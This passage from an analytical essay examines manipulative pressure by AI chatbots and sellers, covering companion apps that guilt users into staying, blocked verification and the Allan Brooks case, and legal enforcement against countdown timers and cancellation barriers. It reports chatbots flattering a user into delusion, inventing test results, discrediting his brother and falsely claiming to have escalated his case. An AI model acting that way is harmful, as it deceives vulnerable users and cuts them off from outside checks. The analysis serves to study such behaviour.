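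Nobody has yet confirmed that prediction, and guilt did not explain the results of the 2025 experiments. This result is only weak evidence against the prediction, since few people feel responsible for a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. The finding that longer conversations made no difference doesn't rule it out either, because that finding covered only the fear-of-missing-out message, which works by making people curious.

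The farewell also makes the flatterer (case D) a little easier to deal with, because if it starts to sound wounded whenever the user says goodbye, a reviewer can object to a particular message. But users often leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in only 12 per cent of conversations on Flourish and 23 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, though the share passed half in the longest conversations.

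Designers can remove these tactics without making companions cold. De Freitas would keep constant availability, validation and empathy, and remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and language about physically holding the user back. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, similarly recommends "ease of exit", which means the chatbot lets conversations end naturally and doesn't express jealousy or neediness when users leave.

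### Friction and persistence that protect people

Good assistants also sometimes add friction or persist after a refusal. An assistant may ask for confirmation before deleting files, or suggest a crisis line again after a suicidal user has refused it. If all friction and persistence counted as manipulation, an assistant would have to delete the files immediately and drop the subject of suicide to avoid being manipulative.

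A pause before an action protects the user when the action is hard to reverse. A deleted file may be gone for good, but a user who ends a chat can usually come back in five minutes, so a pause before leaving normally protects nothing. De Freitas and colleagues' own software asked everyone who clicked "End Conversation" whether they were sure, though the question didn't protect them from any harm. It also appeared after the neutral goodbye, so it can't explain the differences between the groups.

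Permanently deleting a companion is a harder case. It may destroy years of messages, so the app has a good reason to ask for confirmation, but this is also when the company most wants to keep the customer. The app could say "Your chat history can't be restored", or it could have the companion say "I'll be gone forever. Is that what you want?" Both messages add one step and refer to the same loss, so a definition based only on the number of steps would miss the difference in their content.

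The user's stated aims help here. Someone who asks an assistant to clear out old drafts probably doesn't want to lose their tax records, so "This folder also contains your 2025 tax return. Delete it too?" serves the request. Pleading with users to stay goes against what they have just asked for.

Users sometimes state conflicting aims. A person learning Spanish might ask an app to argue with them if they try to quit, and then try to quit. The app is doing what they asked if it argues, at least once. But an AI companion could abuse the same principle by saying "You promised in March that you'd never leave me." A workable rule might be to follow the user's latest statement unless they foresaw changing their mind and asked the assistant to resist.

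The two tests conflict in the case of the crisis line. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, nearly always in their first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

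If we judge by stated aims, Gemini is nagging and Claude is respecting a refusal. Considering reversibility favours Gemini's persistence, because suicide can't be undone. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, though they say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. It seems right to give irreversibility more weight when someone's life may be at stake, but it can't justify persistence in every case, or an insurance salesman could use it to defend phoning a family every evening.

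Repeating a referral differs from pleading with a user to stay because it directs them to someone else. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17). An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, responded to one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, so the reply wasn't indifferent. But a reviewer who counted only repeated requests would find no fault with that reply, even though the model was taking on the role of confidant that companion apps compete for.

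Persisting after a refusal can also help a person reconsider instead of wearing them down. People trained to help someone in a suicidal crisis learn to find out what is stopping that person from getting help. A chatbot might ask, "Is it the phone call that puts you off? There's a service you can text." This returns to the subject but adds an option the user may not have considered. Chatbots urged the user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked about such obstacles in only 173 of them.

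## Blocked verification: keeping people from advice and independent checks

A chatbot that keeps suggesting a crisis line is trying to bring somebody else into the conversation. Someone who blocks verification tries to keep other people out, because they might reveal that a claim is false or that the proposed action is unwise. There are four common ways to do it:

- asking for secrecy, by telling the person not to mention the matter to others
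- discrediting other advisers, often before they have said anything
- making the check slow or costly, so that it is still possible but hardly seems worth the trouble
- offering oneself as the check, by answering "How do I know this is true?" with one's own assurance or with a source one controls

In the ten-minute transfer (case B), the assistant discredits the bank by saying its staff would try to talk the user out of moving the money, and a user who rings them risks missing the deadline. The assistant in the calm falsehood (case A) does none of these things. Its claim about the deposit guarantee is false, but a user who spends the weekend checking will probably find that out.

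### How fraudsters combine them

In a familiar telephone fraud, the caller claims to work in the bank's security department and says that a dishonest employee at the customer's branch is stealing from the account. The caller tells the customer to move the money to a "safe account" without telling the branch why, since that would alert the thief. The caller also warns that the cashier may be involved, so that the customer will distrust any questions the cashier asks. The caller insists on staying on the line, so the customer would have to hang up during the supposed theft to ask anyone else. If the customer still has doubts, someone posing as a police officer rings a few minutes later to confirm the story.

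Worried questions from a cashier would normally make the customer trust the caller less. But if the caller has already convinced the customer that the cashier is a thief who will ask such questions, hearing them will make the customer trust the caller more.

The FTC's standard advice is to end the call and contact the organisation on a number that the customer already has or finds independently, such as the one on the back of a bank card. The customer doesn't have to judge the caller's story, and the caller can't choose who answers. Even this has sometimes failed. On some landlines a call ended only when the person who had made it hung up, so a fraudster could stay connected, play a dialling tone, and "answer" when the customer dialled the bank. A check is only independent if the other party can't intercept it. (Banks delay some suspicious payments partly to leave time for such a call, and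 courts sometimes ask whether a person who signed under pressure had independent advice.)

### Why discouraging a cheap check is evidence

An honest adviser loses little when a client makes a quick check, such as a five-minute call to the bank, because it will probably confirm the advice. A dishonest adviser may lose the sale. Dishonest advisers can therefore be expected to discourage quick checks more often, so a client who hears an adviser do this has some evidence that the adviser is dishonest.

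Suppose that 5 per cent of advisers are dishonest, and that 40 per cent of dishonest advisers discourage checking, compared with 2 per cent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 advisers, 500 are dishonest, and 200 of those discourage checking. The other 9,500 are honest, and 190 of those discourage it. So 200 of the 390 advisers who make such a remark are dishonest:

P(dishonest | remark) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 51%

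One remark raises the probability that the adviser is dishonest from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent, although the client still doesn't know whether anything the adviser said was true. The result depends heavily on the assumed rates.

| Advisers who are dishonest | Dishonest advisers who discourage checking | Honest advisers who discourage checking | Probability of dishonesty after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
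| 5% | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 81% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 5% |

Honest people quite often discourage expensive checks. A surveyor, for example, may sincerely tell a house buyer that a second survey would be a waste of £800. If 10 per cent of honest advisers would say something similar, the remark raises the probability of dishonesty only to 17 per cent. Discouraging a check is therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty when the check costs almost nothing.

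Not hearing such a remark is weak reassurance. In the original example, 60 per cent of dishonest advisers say nothing against checking, so a client who hears no such remark should lower the probability that the adviser is dishonest only from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent. Fraudsters could also learn to avoid the remark. If only 5 per cent of them still made it, hearing it would raise the probability to just 12 per cent, but more of their victims would ring the bank.

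The calculation is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may give bad advice without being dishonest. It can use "wrong" in place of "dishonest", but the rates could then be different. A fraudster discourages checks because they would expose the fraud. A language model that learned to do this in training might do it equally often whether its advice is right or wrong, as in the last row of the table. In that case, the remark would be no evidence that the advice is wrong.

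The remark would still do harm. Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's financial advice is wrong and that a phone call to check it would catch nine errors in ten. Talking users out of the call would raise the rate at which they act on wrong advice from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

A chatbot can easily offer itself as the check, because the user is already asking it questions. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, he talked to it for 300 hours over 21 days and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical framework that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He is now suing OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) gives his side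 and reproduces some of ChatGPT's messages.

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. When he asked whether it was stuck in a role play, it told him he wasn't "hallucinating this" and cited his supposed success in cracking encryption keys. It had written some real programs to attack encryption, but when they made little progress it falsely told him they had worked. Tarsney's proposed safeguard was for users to ask a truthful AI system whether further research would change their mind. Brooks tried something similar, but the system he asked wasn't truthful.

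On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that the brother "wasn't here for the whole process" and didn't know how methodical Brooks had been. It treated Brooks's requests for peer review and expert opinion as a sign that he wasn't deluded. It also offered to write a simpler version of the story for the brother, but said Brooks didn't need his brother to believe him.

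ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn government agencies and security professionals about the danger to encryption, and drafted the messages. The only person who replied was a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a national security agency was probably watching him. Brooks texted a friend to forget everything and not to mention it to anyone.

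It is less clear whether ChatGPT directly asked for secrecy. The complaint quotes a later message in which ChatGPT says Brooks told nobody the full extent of it "because you were told *not* to". This is weak evidence that it gave such an instruction, because ChatGPT was making up other things about its own conduct around the same time.

Brooks finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

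The journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and asked each for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had. The journalists concluded that Gemini had been sceptical with Brooks because it received the whole fantastic story in one message, instead of helping to build it piece by piece. An independent check therefore has to be independent of the conversation as well as the company. Someone who pastes a long chat into a rival chatbot may get a less independent opinion than someone who describes the claim from scratch.

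*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers replayed real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the next reply. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time, and 41.1 per cent of the time when given 350 extra messages of earlier conversation.

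Once Brooks understood what had happened, he wanted to report it. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT told Brooks that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he questioned this, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether automatic flags exist. After the exchange with ChatGPT, Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and an early reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

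| What ChatGPT did | False statement | Blocked verification |
|---|---|---|
| Told Brooks that the discovery was real | Yes | Yes, by offering itself as the check |
| Reported successful tests | Yes | Yes, because invented results took the place of a real test |
| Said his brother hadn't seen the whole process | No, though it implied that the brother was wrong | Yes, by discrediting an adviser |
| Explained the experts' silence as a sign of importance | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Yes, because silence no longer counted against the theory |
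| Urged him to contact government agencies | No, this was a request | No |
| Said it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI | Yes | Partly, because a user who believed it had less reason to contact the company |

The content-based definition fits this case well because most of what ChatGPT did wrong involved saying something false. One truthful answer to an early reality check might have ended the episode. To address the claims about escalation, Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly, which is also a remedy for false statements.

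A chatbot can only give a truthful answer about a mathematical theory if it can judge the mathematics. But it doesn't need any mathematics to tell someone who asks whether he is delusional that he should show the work to a mathematician and take his brother's worry seriously. ChatGPT was right that Brooks's brother hadn't followed the theory, but the brother was worried about mania, which someone who has known Brooks for years is well placed to notice.

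According to the complaint, Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one long conversation, and they flagged 83 per cent of ChatGPT's messages for over-validation and 91 per cent for affirming the user's uniqueness. Such measures of tone would have caught the conversation, but they measure praise and not whether a reply makes the user less likely to listen to somebody else.

### Chat logs from 19 users

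Brooks's case became known because it went badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 users, but they were also selected for harm, since all of them or their families had reported psychological harm. The researchers recruited them through a survey and a support group and collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. After reading samples, they drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots say. Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, and the researchers counted scores above a cutoff. On 560 messages, its labels agreed moderately with the researchers' own (kappa = 0.57).

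None of the codes covers asking for secrecy or discouraging outside advice. Three come close.

| Code | What counts | Average share of a user's chatbot messages | Result of the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents its abilities | Claiming to do or know something it can't | 36.7% | Confirmed 5 of 14 flagged messages |
| Claims a unique connection | Contrasting itself with other people, as in "I'm the only one who gets you" | 7.7% | Confirmed 7 of 11 flagged messages |
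| Dismisses counterevidence | Explaining away credible evidence against the story | 2.7% | The sample contained no examples |

The rate for misrepresented abilities is probably much too high, because the researchers confirmed so few of the flagged messages. Claims of a unique connection are better supported, and 17 of the 19 users received at least five of them. A chatbot that says nobody else understands the user gives them a reason to ignore their friends, even if it never tells them to. In one of the logs, the user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had tried to suppress. As with the cashier in the bank fraud, the story then explained why other people objected.

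The share of messages is also a poor measure of blocked verification, because one request for secrecy can affect a user for weeks. Brooks's 50 reality checks were about 1 per cent of his more than 5,000 exchanges with ChatGPT, but they were the points at which he might have stopped.

Other sources describe more direct cases. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises press reports about chatbots and users in mental-health crises. In one report, a chatbot advised a man to cut all his social ties. In another, a mother said a chatbot had described her son's parents as dangerous. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental-health conversations, includes a reply that supported secrecy when there was a risk of self-harm.

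Newer models seem to do this less, but not uniformly. Moore and Mock's team measured a category that combines claims of a unique connection with expressions of romance and friendship. It appeared in 67.0 per cent of the original replies, 53.4 per cent of those from a version of Grok 4.20, 27.0 per cent from Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.1 per cent from GPT-5.4. Part of the fall arises because the researchers chose these conversations for their bad original replies. When they reran GPT-4o on the same material, its rate was only 36.0 per cent.

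Nepal and colleagues come closer to measuring blocked verification in their coding scheme for chatbot replies to suicidal users who refuse outside help. They code separately whether a reply presses the user to seek help and whether it validates confiding only in the chatbot, since a reply can do both. They also distinguish releasing the user from an obligation ("You don't have to tell anyone tonight") from endorsing the arrangement ("This can stay between us").

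### When an adviser is right to warn against a source

Good advisers also steer people away from particular sources. A bank tells customers not to ring the number in a suspicious text message. A domestic abuse support worker may tell a woman planning to leave her partner not to discuss the plan with him. A definition that counted every such warning as blocked verification would classify some good advice as manipulative.

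Supporters of the structural definition can reply that steering someone away from one source is different from steering them away from all. This works for the bank and the abusive partner, but it would also count the ten-minute transfer as non-manipulative, because the assistant rules out only the bank. The user could still ring a sister, but she probably knows nothing about savings accounts. Whether the user can reach someone competent in the time available matters more than how many sources are left, and in ten minutes the bank may be the only competent source they can reach.

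A manipulative AI can also discredit the people a user relies on for advice, one at a time. It might tell the user that their brother doesn't understand, later that their doctor is too cautious, and later still that their friend is jealous. Each warning concerns one person and may even be true, so a reviewer who reads only one reply at a time will find nothing wrong.

Some instructions to keep a secret are harmless. Banks tell customers never to share a security code with anyone, including the bank's own staff. This restricts what customers disclose but doesn't stop them from asking whether a message is genuine. An automated search for phrases such as "don't tell anyone" would confuse these instructions with ones that keep people from seeking advice or checking a claim.

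A better test is whether the adviser leaves the person free to consult another competent source that the adviser doesn't control. The bank passes because it directs customers to the number on their card. The abuse adviser passes if the woman can discuss the plan with a helpline or a lawyer, who could also tell her if the warning about her partner seemed mistaken. The fraudster fails because the "police officer" is someone the fraudster supplied.

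This test suits chatbots because they usually have only the user's account. A user who says their parents are dangerous may be describing real abuse or a paranoid delusion, and the chatbot often can't tell which. It can suggest a doctor or a helpline in either case without deciding whether the parents are dangerous.

The test still gives the wrong answer when no safe source exists. A dissident in a police state may get an honest warning that every local lawyer and newspaper reports to the government. That warning reads the same as a manipulator's attempt to isolate someone. Such a warning is also much weaker evidence of dishonesty where honest ones are common.

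## How the law judges pressure, and what enforcement has had to prove

Judges were cancelling agreements because of unfair pressure long before countdown timers or chatbots existed. Lawyers in the English-speaking world call this pressure undue influence. A 1966 California appeal decision lists its typical signs, several of which also appear in the ten-minute transfer (case B).

### The sleepless teacher

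Donald Odorizzi taught at an elementary school in California. In June 1964 police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, questioned him and released him on bail. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and the school's principal came to his apartment. By his account, they said that they wanted to help him, that he should resign immediately and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. He said they also told him that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he refused, but would keep quiet if he resigned at once, so he could still find a teaching job elsewhere. He signed the resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed a month later, but the district wouldn't take him back, so he sued.

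The trial court dismissed Odorizzi's complaint without hearing evidence. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, the appeal judge, Fleming (1966), went through the possible grounds. Duress failed because the officials had threatened only to start dismissal proceedings, which the law required them to do. Fraud failed because Odorizzi hadn't alleged that the officials knowingly said anything false. Mistake failed because both sides knew the material facts.

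The doctrine of undue influence survived, and Fleming describes it as persuasion "which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Fleming says it doesn't require misrepresentation. Its two elements are an unusually susceptible person and excessive pressure, and a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Fleming also lists seven signs of excessive pressure.

| Sign of excessive pressure | Structural feature | Present in case B? | Present in the alarm (case C)? |
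|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | None directly, though a tired person deliberates badly | No | No |
| Completion in an unusual place | None directly, though it is hard to walk out of your own home | No | No |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Urgency | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Urgency | Mildly | Probably |
| Several persuaders against one person | Foreclosed deliberation | No | No |
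| No independent adviser for the weaker party | Blocked verification | Yes | No |
| Statements that there is no time to consult advisers | Urgency and blocked verification | Nearly, since the assistant says not to ring the bank | Partly, since checking has to wait |

Fleming doesn't treat any single sign as enough. Pressure may count as excessive when "a number of these elements" occur together, so the signs are evidence of excessive pressure rather than a definition of it. Counting the signs would also separate the transfer from the alarm by only one or two. The transfer might not qualify as undue influence anyway, because its user is presumably rested and is asked in a friendly way not to ring the bank.

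A hypothetical in the opinion supports a structural definition better than the list does. Fleming imagines the superintendent seeking the same resignation by waiting a day or two and calling Odorizzi into his office during business hours. The superintendent explains the law on suspension, mentions resignation as an alternative, and tells Odorizzi to consult anyone he likes and come back the next day. Fleming thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could then have complained of excessive pressure. The officials want the same thing in both versions and could be equally truthful in both, so the difference lies in how the decision is structured.

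The appeal court decided only that Odorizzi's complaint could go ahead, not whether his account was accurate or whether he should win. Fleming also admits that courts had rarely set aside bargains made by people who pressed hard without misrepresenting anything. He does not accept ordinary regret as a reason to undo a sale, so a woman who buys an unfashionable dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles has to keep it.

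One of the older cases in the opinion suggests how to judge haste without direct evidence of intent. Four of a dead man's relatives visited his pregnant widow within a day or two of his funeral and persuaded her to give up her share of his estate. The business could have waited weeks, and nobody explained the hurry, so the court inferred that they had chosen the moment because she was weak. Someone could likewise ask an AI system's operator to explain why the system hurried a user. For the carbon monoxide alarm, the answer is obvious. In case B, the operator would have to explain why the assistant mentioned the offer so late.

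### Independent advice in English law

English law has dealt with blocked verification most directly in disputes about family homes. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords considered several cases in which a wife had offered the family home as security for her husband's business debts. When the businesses failed, the lenders wanted the houses, and the wives argued that their husbands had pressed or misled them into signing.

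The judges decided that a lender should be on its guard whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, and extended this to other non-commercial relationships. The lender must contact her directly, tell her that it wants a solicitor's confirmation that they have advised her, and give the solicitor the financial details. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain the documents and the risk of losing the house, and make clear that she is free to refuse. A lender that receives the solicitor's confirmation can usually rely on her signature.

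This rule makes the party that stands to gain arrange the check. By analogy, the assistant in case B would have to put the user in touch with someone competent before taking the money, and refraining from disparaging the bank wouldn't be enough. But the judges also accepted that a person can receive good advice, understand a transaction perfectly, and still sign because of someone else's influence. They also allowed the same solicitor to act for the husband unless there was a conflict of interest, so the adviser might not be fully independent.

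English courts can also presume undue influence without evidence of any particular act of pressure. The person must have trusted someone else to look after their affairs, and the transaction must be one that calls for an explanation, such as a very large gift. This reasoning fits the flatterer (case D) better than any of the three structural features does. If the user gave a large sum to the company behind the assistant after weeks of praise, a court following this reasoning would ask how the trust arose and why the user made the gift, and wouldn't need to find a message that set a deadline. But the presumption concerns transactions, and the flatterer's user may never make one that calls for an explanation.

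### Aggressive practices and false time limits

Consumer law lets regulators stop a sales method altogether, whereas a claim of undue influence frees one person from one agreement. The EU's main statute on the subject, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, separates misleading practices from aggressive ones. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs, or is likely to impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice. It must also be likely to lead to a decision that the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made.

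The directive gives "undue influence" a narrower meaning than Fleming's. The trader has to exploit a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Courts consider, among other factors, the timing, location and persistence of the practice, the exploitation of a misfortune that affects the consumer's judgement, and disproportionate barriers to ending a contract or switching to a competitor. A chatbot that somebody has confided in for months is more plausibly in a position of power over them than a shop is over someone browsing its website.

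In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company. The company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts, and customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The court held that this wasn't automatically aggressive, even if customers couldn't study the terms at leisure, but that it could become aggressive if the courier added pressure. The court's examples included warning that a delay would mean worse terms later, and saying that the courier might get a bad appraisal if the customer didn't sign. The court didn't say that a warning about worse terms had to be false to make the practice aggressive.

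The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One entry covers falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available for only a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". The entry describes the harm as depriving consumers of enough time or opportunity to make an informed choice, which is a structural harm. But truthfully announcing the same deadline causes the same harm and isn't on the list.

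Other entries ban conduct that need not involve a falsehood. Traders may not give consumers the impression that they can't leave the premises without signing, ignore a request to leave someone's home, or keep making unwanted calls. They also may not tell a customer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if the customer doesn't buy. This last ban resembles a rule against the companion app's plea not to leave, although it applies only to buying. The UK copied these rules while it was an EU member, and its own Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has contained similar ones since April 2025.

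Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is worded more broadly. It bars online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The European Commission may issue guidance on three practices the article names, none of which depends on a false statement: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice they have made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

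But Article 25 has a limited reach. It covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so a private conversation with an assistant may well fall outside it. It also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law, including most sales tactics. In an early decision under the article, in December 2025, the Commission found that X had deceived users by selling its blue "verified" tick without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems has its own requirement of significant harm.

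### Eight enforcement cases

These statutes give regulators several ways to challenge pressure without proving that anyone lied. The table shows which ones they have used in eight prominent cases about subscriptions, timers and unwanted purchases.

| Case | Pressured action | Design feature | Legal element | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime, US | Subscribe, then stay subscribed | Unclear sign-up pages; three more confirmations after "End Membership" | Proved: took billing details before disclosing terms. Alleged: unclear terms, no informed consent, no simple way to cancel | $2.5 billion settlement, 2025 |
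| Epic Games, US | Buy items in a game; accept disputed charges | Confusing buttons; locked accounts | Alleged: charges without consent; locking out customers who disputed them | $245 million for refunds, 2023 |
| Epic Games, Netherlands | Buy items in a game | 24-hour timers; "Get it now" buttons; a rotating shop | Found, and upheld in court: false timers, direct exhortation of children, complex offer under time pressure | €1.125 million in fines and a binding instruction |
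| Adobe, US | Stay subscribed | Termination fee in small print; extra steps, offers and warnings | Alleged: hidden terms, no simple way to cancel | $75 million penalty and $75 million in free services, 2026 |
| Emma Sleep, UK | Buy a mattress quickly | Timers, "high demand" messages, discounts | Admitted: misleading claims | Court order and undertakings, 2026 |
| Simba Sleep, UK | Buy a mattress quickly | Timers, "was" prices | Alleged: misleading claims | Undertakings, 2024 |
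| Wowcher, UK | Buy a deal; join a paid scheme | Daily timers; a pre-ticked box | Alleged: misleading claims, sign-up without full understanding | Undertakings and over £4 million in refunds, 2024 |
| Marks Electrical, UK | Pay for extras | Extras selected in advance | Admitted: charging without consent | £720,000 fine and about £600,000 in refunds, 2026 |

### Amazon and Adobe

The American subscription cases rest mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which Congress passed in 2010. A company that charges customers until they cancel must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The last duty concerns how cancellation works, so a company can break it without saying anything untrue.

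The FTC accused Amazon of breaking all three. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that customers who clicked "End Membership" had to confirm their decision three more times before the membership ended. Days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled for the FTC on when Amazon disclosed its terms at sign-up, because screenshots showed that it took billing details first. He left the cancellation process to the jury because, according to Morton's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (2025), he found competing evidence on whether it was simple and on what "simple" means in the Act. Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury had decided.

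According to the FTC, unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million consumers. Amazon's settlement consists of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) says that Amazon neither admits nor denies the allegations, except as specifically stated in the order.

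The order changes how customers join and cancel Prime much more than the pre-trial ruling alone would suggest. Amazon must offer a clear way to decline Prime, and can't label that option "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process can't be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. Under the refund scheme, customers who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period automatically get back up to $51. These criteria are a practical way to identify people who probably never wanted the subscription, without requiring them to show what they were thinking when they clicked.

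In March 2026 the US government reached a similar settlement with Adobe. The Justice Department's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations* describes a proposed court order that would require Adobe to pay $75 million in civil penalties and give customers $75 million in free services. The government had accused Adobe of hiding an early termination fee in fine print and of filling the cancellation process with unnecessary steps, delays, offers and warnings. Thacker (2026) reports in *Adobe to pay $75 million to settle US subscription terms lawsuit* that Adobe disputed the claims and admitted no wrongdoing.

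Adobe's cancellation fee has a content-based fault, because customers didn't know about it when they signed up, and a structural one, because it made leaving expensive. In its 2024 announcement of the lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that Adobe had used the fee as "a powerful retention tool". The settlement requires Adobe to disclose any such fee, and how it calculates it, before customers enrol, and to provide easy ways to cancel. But the terms the department announced still let Adobe charge the fee, so leaving may cost customers just as much even if they know about it.

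### Epic Games and timers that tell the truth

Regulators on two continents pursued Epic Games over Fortnite, a game that is free to play and sells costumes and dances for the players' characters. The FTC's case was mostly about consent. It alleged that the arrangement of the buttons led players to buy things with a single press, and that children could run up charges without a parent's involvement. It also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies, which punished people for trying to get their money back. Epic paid $245 million for refunds. (A separate $275 million penalty concerned children's privacy.)

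The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), came much closer to judging pressure alone. Its *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023) found three violations and treated them differently.

The case against the false timers was straightforward. Some sets of items appeared beside a 24-hour countdown, but half of the 60 sets that officials recorded stayed on sale for longer. The 14 sets for which officials established the exact sale period were available for 15 days on average. ACM fined Epic €562,500 for the timers under the blacklist, and the same amount for urging children to buy in advertisements with phrases such as "Get it now". The blacklist bans direct exhortations to children to buy, even if the advertisement is accurate.

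The remaining violation concerned two sections of the shop where the timer was accurate. The selection changed every 24 hours, though some items stayed. Epic argued that a timer is lawful if the change it announces takes place. ACM disagreed, holding that even an accurate timer can be unlawful under the general duty of professional diligence if it is part of a design that exploits customers' weaknesses. Children had to judge a complicated and unpredictable selection within a day. Because the timer ran out at midnight, a child who played after school might have only until bedtime.

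ACM expressly said that it wasn't accusing Epic of withholding essential information. The finding is therefore unusually good evidence that the law can prohibit time pressure even when the seller has said nothing false, although uncertainty about which items would vanish was also part of the problem. The remedy addressed both problems. Epic had to show when each item would leave the shop, and children should no longer have to decide within 24 hours.

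ACM issued a binding instruction instead of a fine for this violation, partly because its published guidelines had described only misleading timers, not a combination of features like this one. Epic complied but appealed. It didn't contest the finding on false timers, so the court case concerned the other two findings. ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026) reports that the court upheld the regulator on every point in January 2026, with a further appeal still possible.

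ACM had only indirect evidence that the accurate timers changed what children bought. It relied on published research about scarcity and impulse buying, including a paper from a scientific journal for readers aged 8 to 15. Epic objected that several of the studies showed only correlations, and ACM conceded this but found the causal explanation plausible. One result of the card experiment by Sugden and colleagues points the other way, since the adult participants accepted fewer expiring offers when they had less time. But the Dutch rule requires only that consumers may make a different decision, and ACM judged the effect on an average child, so its ruling might not extend to adults.

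### Countdown clocks in the UK

British regulators have concentrated on misleading countdown timers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the mattress company Emma Sleep in 2022 and took it to court in 2024 (CMA, 2026). In May 2026 Emma admitted using misleading countdown timers and false claims about demand and discounts. CMA's *Emma Group* (2022), the regulator's page on the case, says that these practices had "created false pressure on consumers". The word "false" matters because Emma may still use a timer if it is accurate.

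Emma's undertakings partly replace the question of whether a timer's deadline is true with a rule about dates. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Emma can't use a timer if the same promotion, or a substantially similar one, runs within 28 days of its expiry, or 21 days for Black Friday sales. An inspector can check this by comparing dates. The rule makes a deadline more meaningful, but it would still allow a genuine ten-minute offer followed by a month at full price.

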